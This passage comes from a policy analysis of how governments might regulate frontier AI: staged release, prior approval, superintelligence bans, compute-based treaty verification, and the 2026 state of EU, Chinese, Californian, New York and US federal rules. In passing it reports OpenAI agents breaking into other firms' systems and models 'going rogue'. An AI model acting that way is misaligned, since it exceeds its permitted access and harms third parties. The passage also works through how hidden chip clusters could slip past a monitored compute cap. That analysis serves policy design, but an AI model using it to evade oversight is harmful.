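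The best rule is a fixed fee for taking part, no charge for each further step of development, and a hard limit. A charge per step could make the developer stop too soon. Without one, the developer can respond freely to what it learns. If it learns something bad enough to make it stop, the regulator would want it to stop too, because the developer is more eager than the regulator to continue.

The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. If nothing has gone wrong so far, the developer may reasonably become confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. An ordinary tax on each step only raises the confidence the developer needs to continue. In the worst case, each step without a disaster leaves the developer just confident enough to take another.

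The expected damage can keep growing during this time. Suppose each step halves the chance that the developer is continuing with a dangerous technology, but triples the damage if it is. The expected damage then grows by half each step, and after ten steps it is nearly 58 times its starting value. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, the losses have no upper bound if the regulator is more than twice as risk-averse as the developer. A tax that rose steeply enough would also stop the developer.

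The regulator can move the limit as it learns, but only in response to its own beliefs. It learns very little from the developer's wish to continue, because weakly and strongly optimistic developers both want to continue. The developer can still change the regulator's mind by providing evidence that the regulator can check. Expertise is therefore valuable, because officials who can't interpret a test result have no good reason to raise the limit.

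Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that the number of operations used in training could measure how far AI development has gone. A limit on that number would have the same weaknesses as any compute threshold, one of which is that developers can improve a model after training. Counting users is easier, but a limit on users would not restrict a dangerous model that the developer uses only internally.

### Asking permission first

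A limit that changes with the regulator's beliefs is usually put into law as prior approval or licensing. Under prior approval, a developer may not release a model until the regulator agrees. Licensing covers the company instead, and the regulator can suspend the licence if the company breaks its conditions.

Medicines are the best-known precedent. The United States began to require evidence of safety before sale in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries, it also required proof that drugs work. A company typically tries a new drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, and the regulator can withdraw its approval later. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a similar staged policy.

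The system harms some patients by delaying drugs that would have helped them, and this harm is easy to overlook because those patients seldom know about the drugs under review. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, though critics thought part of the fall had other causes.

Drug trials also miss rare harms. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of appearing in nobody in a trial of 3,000 people. Trials can miss even common problems. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a later trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

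Requiring approval before release would probably work less well for AI than for drugs. A drug is the same substance 20 years later, so a long trial takes up a modest part of its useful life. If a leading AI model stays competitive for six months, a two-month review takes up a third of that. A drug trial also observes the people whom the drug might harm. A test of an AI model is unlikely to include a terrorist who would misuse it, and if a terrorist used the model to cause an epidemic, most of the victims would be people who had never used it.

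*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval system for frontier AI. It argues that liability is unlikely to make developers careful enough, because the possible harms are so hard to foresee. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that innovation should go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm. On this view, prior approval entrenches established companies, delays new ones and suppresses small experiments.

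The concern that requiring approval favors established companies is serious. If approval costs $10 million, it takes 1% of a $1 billion research budget but 20% of a $50 million one. A government could reduce the problem by requiring approval only from the largest developers, but it would then miss some dangerous models from small ones. Waiting for demonstrable harm, however, makes sense only if somebody can still withdraw the technology at that point. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but if an open-weight model helps somebody start an epidemic, its developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

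*Regulation with Experimentation* (2022) examines how approval, liability and later withdrawal work together, and concludes that regulators who require approval should be lenient in granting it. It also argues that liability should not apply to activities that bring large benefits to other people, because it would discourage people from undertaking them. Leniency is reasonable when the regulator can correct a mistake by withdrawing the product. But a regulator cannot withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so it should demand more evidence before approving their release.

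### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic staged the release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, without any regulator ordering it to. It judged the model far better at hacking than earlier models and, under a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Guerreiro and colleagues write that people had often found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society, and they cite Glasswing as exactly the behaviour their model describes.

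About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

The case for holding the model back depends on how much it would have helped attackers. If it was much better than earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks, releasing it to everyone at once would have helped criminals before defenders could use it to find and fix those flaws.

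The option-value example leaves out one benefit of waiting, which is time to make repairs. In the example, the developer waits only for information, and the damage from a dangerous model stays the same. With hacking, defenders can use the delay to reduce that damage. Gans treats such preparation as a separate policy that lowers d, and finds that it reduces the value of releasing early to learn. But the delay helps only until a rival releases a model with the same abilities.

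Glasswing was better suited to showing what the model could do than how people would misuse it, because Anthropic had chosen the participants for their interest in defence. They could not show what criminals would try to do with the model or how well the public version's safeguards would stop them. Adding more participants of the same kind would not have solved this, because the test-size formula assumes that testers resemble later users, and Anthropic had deliberately chosen people who did not.

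The second stage also allowed more options than approval or withdrawal. Anthropic added safeguards to the public version and kept a separate version for organisations it trusted. It was still doing this in November 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and offered Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, to cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations that applied. When the danger depends on who is using the model, this seems better than giving everybody the same access after a trial period.

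Anthropic decided who took part, what counted as a good enough result and when the limited stage ended. It may have judged all of this well, but it also stood to earn money from a general release. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule, Anthropic's confidence would not have been enough to raise the limit. A regulator would have had to see the evidence first, and could have asked whether the participants had repaired the flaws they found.

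## When is a ban the best choice?

Unlike staged release, a ban does not assume that a model will be fit for somebody to use once its developer has learned enough about it. A ban can cover a use of AI, a single product, a capability, or any training run above a certain size. Governments have already tried banning uses and products. To address the worst dangers, campaigners and some legislators want to ban capabilities or large training runs, but such bans are much harder to write into law and enforce.

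### Bans on uses and products

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, including reading emotions at work or school, predicting crime from a person's personality alone, and building face databases by scraping photographs from the internet. A violation can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments also backed a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

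*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Article 5 of the EU AI Act for leaving companies free to develop the systems it prohibits, relying mostly on fines, and taking effect only when harm has become measurable. The point about harm is overstated, since a regulator can act against emotion-reading software in an office without showing that it hurt anybody. The freedom to develop such software matters little, because it does no damage on its developer's computer. That freedom would matter a great deal for a model that can help make a pathogen, because somebody could steal the model before any lawful use began.

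Bans on uses have the advantage of not driving the harm abroad. An employer in Lyon who uses emotion-reading software breaks the law whether the software comes from China or France.

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT worked well for making OpenAI negotiate but poorly for keeping determined users from the product. In March, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy. The authority saw no legal basis for using personal data in training and objected that OpenAI didn't check users' ages. It then listed the changes it wanted, OpenAI made enough of them, and the service returned after about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimates that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.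 More people also began using tools that get around internet blocks.

A US order had a similar effect in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Lawfare reports that Anthropic couldn't identify foreign nationals in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Access returned after several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Lawfare describes this as the market's response, though Z.ai must have prepared the model long before.

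### The case for a ban

A ban makes most sense when the harm would be extreme and irreversible, nobody trusts the tests, and violations are easy to see. The usual candidate is superintelligence, meaning AI that is much more capable than people at nearly everything. No existing test can show in advance that such a system would stay under control, and if it escaped, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake. In the earlier example of 100 models, a ban did less total harm than the stricter test once releasing a dangerous model was 266 times as harmful as blocking a safe one, a ratio that extinction would easily exceed.

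*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and argues that no government would accept such a risk from nuclear power. The figure is a matter of opinion. In a 2023 survey the paper cites, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most put the chance below 10%. But even a 1% chance would be far higher than the risks governments accept elsewhere.

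The argument about visible violations comes from the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001) and later work. As Kang summarises it, limits on quantity can make violations easier to detect, which makes enforcement cheaper, and can give enforcers a stronger incentive to act. For example, if a town that wants less drinking on Sundays taxes Sunday sales, an inspector has to check each bar's accounts to find out whether the owner has paid. If the town bans Sunday sales, anyone walking past an open bar can see the violation.

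When violations are easier to detect, smaller penalties can also deter them. Suppose an illegal training run would earn a developer $1 billion. If inspectors catch one violator in ten, the fine has to exceed $10 billion to deter the run. If they catch one in two, a fine over $2 billion is enough, and more firms could pay that.

A ban on large training runs is relatively easy to enforce, because thousands of chips in one place use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. A ban on a capability mostly lacks this advantage, because regulators still have to test whether a model has the capability.

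Some developers might welcome a ban that also bound their rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In the model, mergers, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit themselves can each help in some circumstances, and the paper doesn't single out a ban as the remedy. After OpenAI's agents broke into other firms' systems in July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers "may have to pace" AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

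### What the proposals would forbid

The best-known proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the statement's first signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people had signed within weeks.

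A month later, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that sets out how such a ban might work. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, with Representative Greg Casar as co-sponsor (Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)).

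| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify | Possibly a long record of success in controlling AI, safeguards against misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring |
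| Sanders and Casar's bill | Developing or deploying AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | Nothing; a separate pause on advanced AI ends once a federal regulator has rules in place |

The Statement is a conditional ban by any ordinary definition, although the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Its conditions are vague. Nobody has the job of declaring a scientific consensus, and a few prominent dissenters could prolong the ban for decades or give a government an excuse to ignore it.

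Public support is easier to measure, but the campaign has overstated it. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe. Only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but people can dislike the lack of regulation without opposing the race.

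The wording of the American bill creates a different problem. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Many people would say that the leading models of 2026 already do this, so a court might find that the bill bans products that companies already sell, although its sponsors describe it as a ban on machines that nobody can control. The uncertainty matters because a company that breaks the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. The bill would also set up a cabinet-level agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

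### Outcome, capability or compute

A legislature can define a ban by the outcome it wants to prevent, by what the system can do, or by the computing power that goes into it.

Some campaigners define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. The LessWrong essay objects that a ban based on that outcome would apply only after extinction, when nobody would be left to enforce it. A law can also forbid creating the risk, but a prosecutor would then have to prove that a half-trained model could end humanity, and the developer's experts would dispute this. The ban therefore has to depend on an earlier sign of danger that both prosecutors and developers can observe.

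The essay suggests looking for particular abilities, such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale or deceiving people systematically, and making developers strictly liable for building a system with any of them. This is much more precise, but a developer may not know that a model has a forbidden ability until it has trained and tested the model. By then the weights exist, and somebody can steal them. A capability ban can therefore still stop a release, but it can't reliably stop developers from creating a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues add that once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

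A compute limit suits a ban largely because it applies before training starts. Like any compute threshold, though, it becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

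Combining several limits makes a ban harder to evade. In a comment on *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a supporter describes a proposal to forbid training any model that has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 operations to train, or is likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is under the compute limit, but its developer reported an MMLU score of 90.8%, so the score limit would have ruled it out. But that limit would also have ruled out GPT-4, which scored 86.4% in March 2023 and has not caused a catastrophe. The supporter accepts that the limits may be too strict or too loose and would rather err on the strict side.

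### What arms treaties count

The essay's model for a good ban is nuclear arms control, which it says bans measurable things, such as 8 kg of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Its examples are weaker than they look. International inspectors treat 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and design their checks to detect the loss of that much, but diverting 7 kg is also illegal. The missile limits come from a voluntary export arrangement. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force.

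A better example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, each under inspection by the other side. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. A measurable limit makes cheating easier to detect, but someone still has to respond when cheating is found.

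A ban can fail without inspection. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons completely but set up no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after signing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is probably the best precedent for AI. It forbids any toxic chemical that somebody intends as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has invented yet. It also lists chemicals that factories must declare above set quantities, so inspectors know where to look. A treaty on AI could similarly forbid superintelligence in broad terms and use a compute limit to decide which data centres to inspect. Officials could then lower the limit as algorithms improved, without renegotiating what the treaty forbids. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, borrowed from the chemical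 and nuclear treaties.

Frequent revision would matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a bomb still takes about as much plutonium as it did 50 years ago.

### Checking a limit on training

The MIRI draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses more than 10^22. The ban is strict enough to stop anyone from training another model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, though people could keep using existing models.

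To check compliance with the ban, the United States and China would lead a coalition that finds the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and surprise inspections. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the excess at a monitored site. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first because methods for checking chips remotely are still immature.

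The 16-chip rule seems enough to keep one small hidden group of chips from reaching the upper limit of 10^24 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, 16 of them would take about five years to get there. But they would pass 10^22 in 18 days, so the group could easily carry out training that ought to have approval. A cheat with 50 such groups, linked over the internet, could reach the upper limit in about five weeks if the connections didn't slow the work. The 800 chips would cost $25 million, which is little for a state or a large company.

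Better algorithms would make hiding even easier. If they kept cutting the computation required to a third each year, then after three years a single room could do a job in 67 days that would take it five years now. The draft therefore also restricts research on more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this restriction but consider it unavoidable.

The research ban is the weakest part of the plan. A data centre is easier to detect because it uses as much electricity as a town, while a researcher with a new idea needs only a laptop. To enforce the research ban, the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and on the small number of people with the necessary skills, perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands. That might be enough to find a large secret team, but probably not a few people working alone. In the long run, the ban on large training runs,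 which is fairly easy to enforce, depends on this research ban, which is harder to enforce.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

The most obvious objection to a ban is that it would delay the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps including cures for diseases that kill millions of people a year. Scher and colleagues reply that their treaty permits existing models and specialised AI such as self-driving cars. These exemptions reduce the loss, but the restrictions could last for decades, and Scher and colleagues accept that some useful abilities would be lost.

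Whether a ban is worth the delay depends mainly on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose, using invented figures, that superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year and that a ban delays it by ten years. During the delay, 100 million people die who would otherwise have been saved. If the extra time lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, it saves an expected 400 million of the 8 billion people now alive, so the ban is worthwhile. If it lowers the chance only to 9%, it saves an expected 80 million, and the ban does more harm than good. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a ban considerably. But whether or not they are counted, there is little reason for a ban if nobody makes progress on safety during it.

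Critics also worry that a ban would concentrate power, because officials would track chips, watch researchers and decide who may train which models. Scher and colleagues agree that a government could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse, because superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to someone who wants no rules, but it is less convincing against licensing or staged release, which could put public limits on those few people without a worldwide ban.

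The treaty would itself concentrate some power. Its executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, and other countries would have to trust both. A freeze would also protect the companies that already own the best models, because no newcomer could legally train a rival. A government could regulate those companies' prices or make them share access, but this would take even more state control.

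### Would the work move abroad?

If only one country bans frontier training, developers elsewhere can carry on. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how people have used the fear of losing technological leadership to argue against many kinds of AI safeguards. The objection applies to other instruments too. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that AI firms may move their activities to avoid a tax, and Bengio and colleagues note the same danger with strict rules generally. But a ban gives a firm the strongest reason to leave, because no amount of spending on compliance will let it continue the banned activity.

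An American ban on releasing a model with some dangerous ability might keep that ability from the public for only a few months, because foreign competitors are close behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. For one dangerous ability, cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. A delay of a few months could still be enough time to repair important software, but not to develop a vaccine for an unknown pathogen.

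The lag doesn't show how quickly China would overtake the United States if American development stopped, because followers partly learn from the leader. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). One American official told Reuters that Washington sees this as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). The more the followers depend on copying, the more they would slow down if the leader stopped.

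Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through what this could mean. In the model, the follower advances in two ways:

**follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)**

The second term stands for everything the follower learns from the leader, and δ is about 0.106 a month, so this learning closes roughly a tenth of the gap each month. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress this way. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as the gap narrows, and it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, drawing partly on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A follower that starts three months behind would presumably catch up sooner.

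Gan also finds that limits in one country can make the world less safe. In one version of the example, a cap on monthly risk makes the leader's own development safer but raises the chance of catastrophe worldwide. The cap slows the leader late in development, which lets the follower catch up when both have very capable systems. Reducing what the follower can learn from the leader gives the leader more time. This supports Anthropic's position, as Willison reports it, of cracking down on large-scale distillation without banning open-weight models.

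Cutting off all foreign customers is a cruder method. AEI argues that if American companies can't serve legitimate customers abroad, those customers will buy from competitors. That seems right for ordinary business use, and the added sales would give foreign developers more money for research.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

An international ban would prevent much of the leakage of AI development to countries without a ban, but companies may keep buying chips to run existing models while it lasts. When the ban ends or somebody breaks it, developers could use those chips to train new models, and AI capabilities could jump suddenly.

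In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a developer's research capacity doubles every year. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. After a two-year pause at the start, the developer would have four times the research capacity, and by Gan's formulas the same progress would take about six and a half months.

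However, safety research can continue during the pause. Gan assumes that a year of this research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, so two years would cut it to about 13%. If that is even roughly right, the faster restart would still be much safer than never having paused. But the assumption may be too optimistic, because researchers might not be able to solve the problems of advanced systems without such systems to study. Regulators and hospitals would also have less time to adapt after the restart.

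The growing stock of chips also makes cheating more dangerous. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. One that resumed after two years would need only 5.74 months, so the leader would have to detect the cheating much sooner. Quicker detection takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months.

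Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also carry out extra safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. These durations are all far short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan, let alone the decades that MIRI's researchers have in mind. The obvious remedy is to limit the number of chips as well as their use. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips and the factories that supply them, after which a country might need a decade to rebuild. They chose a milder treaty because they thought governments were more likely to accept it.

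### How quickly could governments agree?

Talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent. Governments discussed them for 13 years before agreeing, on 21 November 2026, to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts now have two years to draft a text, and that nobody has decided whether it will be binding. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a compute limit set at the start of such talks would be about 1.6 million times too high by the time drafting began 13 years later.

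Agreement can come faster after a shock. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. Agreement was easier because only a few companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes were on the way. Frontier AI also has few producers, but no substitute would give a country the same economic and military advantages. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and propose building up to it through smaller steps such as sharing information.

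*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that channeling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities, and proposes bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums as a first step. Individual countries can also prepare to act alone in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in July 2026, would let the federal government quickly order a company to shut down a dangerous system (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). It would not reach open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

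Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asking the American government to support an international effort to develop them. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter doesn't ask anybody to slow down now. Tools to locate chips and check what they are doing will probably take years to develop, and a government that started now could also use them to enforce a licence or a limit on release.

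## Which instruments do current AI laws and bills use?

By December 2026, the European Union, China, California, New York and Illinois had passed binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI, while the US Congress had only bills and drafts. Outside China, nearly all of these texts require developers to manage their own risks and disclose how they do it. None sets a measured limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen or a cyberattack. Powers to stop a particular model had almost disappeared from American bills by 2025 but returned in summer 2026.

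### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from the uses that Article 5 bans and the high-risk systems whose data Article 10 covers. Its rules for general-purpose models mostly require disclosure. Since August 2025, a company that supplies a new one in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

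Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a total that the 30,000 chips in the earlier example would reach in about ten days. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. Under Article 55, the developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties are management-based regulation because the Act doesn't set a result that the model must achieve in the tests.

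A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies more detail. It is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Its safety chapter covers four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer sets its own pass mark by defining levels of each risk and stating which levels it will accept. It also reports to the Commission on each model and normally has to bring in outside evaluators.

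The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine developers, and under Article 93 it can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the American state laws gives officials a comparable power.

### How California's approach changed

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. It gave no test for "unreasonable", so this rule combined a general duty with a ban. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison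 of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the bill also placed duties on companies that supply computing power.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later and which has been in force since January 2026, still relies on size. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

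SB 53 dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. But developers set their own risk thresholds, and if a model crosses one, the developer has to do only what it promised in its framework.

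New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

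CSIS reports that California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, and that New York's legislators removed it from their bill after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which makes its law the strictest of the three on this point.

### China's pass marks

China regulates generative AI largely as a source of public information. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, these requirements amount to prior approval. They apply regardless of how much computing power the model took to train, but not to models that a company uses only internally.

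The accompanying technical standard, which became a national standard in November 2025, sets numerical pass marks. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, and when its staff check a random sample of the model's answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The last limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it when they decide on registration.

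A numerical test is possible here because the standard forbids certain kinds of text. An official can tell whether an answer calls for the overthrow of the government by reading it, but reading an answer about microbiology doesn't show whether a novice could use it. The dangers the standard lists are mainly political offences, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass and still help somebody make a pathogen.

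China also has a design mandate. Since September 2025, it has required services to put visible labels on AI-generated material that might mislead people, and a hidden marker in the file.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal | Management, with a power to stop a model |
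| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue for the main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Emergency office receives reports; attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation | Management and disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Office in the financial regulator; attorney general sues | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Management and disclosure |
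| China's generative AI rules | Public service able to influence opinion | Assess and register before launch, limit content, label output | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension, plus fines under other laws | Prior approval, performance standard and design mandate |

The penalties differ far more than the duties do. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would face a maximum penalty of $600 million in Europe, while one violation in California could cost it $1 million.

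### The bills before Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a further requirement for audits twice a year by private organisations licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models.

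The same two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes its three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model and disclose critical safety incidents. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, with revenue above $50 million, must publish and follow a framework and pay for a yearly audit. Developers in the top tier, which starts at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue, must let a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records assess their safeguards continuously.

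The Act adds the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour but keeps the compute threshold they criticise. A company that never trains a model above 10^26 operations falls outside every tier, whatever it spends. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it, although they would need to lower it if algorithms keep improving. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and the Act would no longer cover it.

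Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different approach in September. Their proposal would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

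In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that combines frameworks, incident reports and outside checks with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty or stopping power | Instrument |
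|---|---|---|---|---|---|
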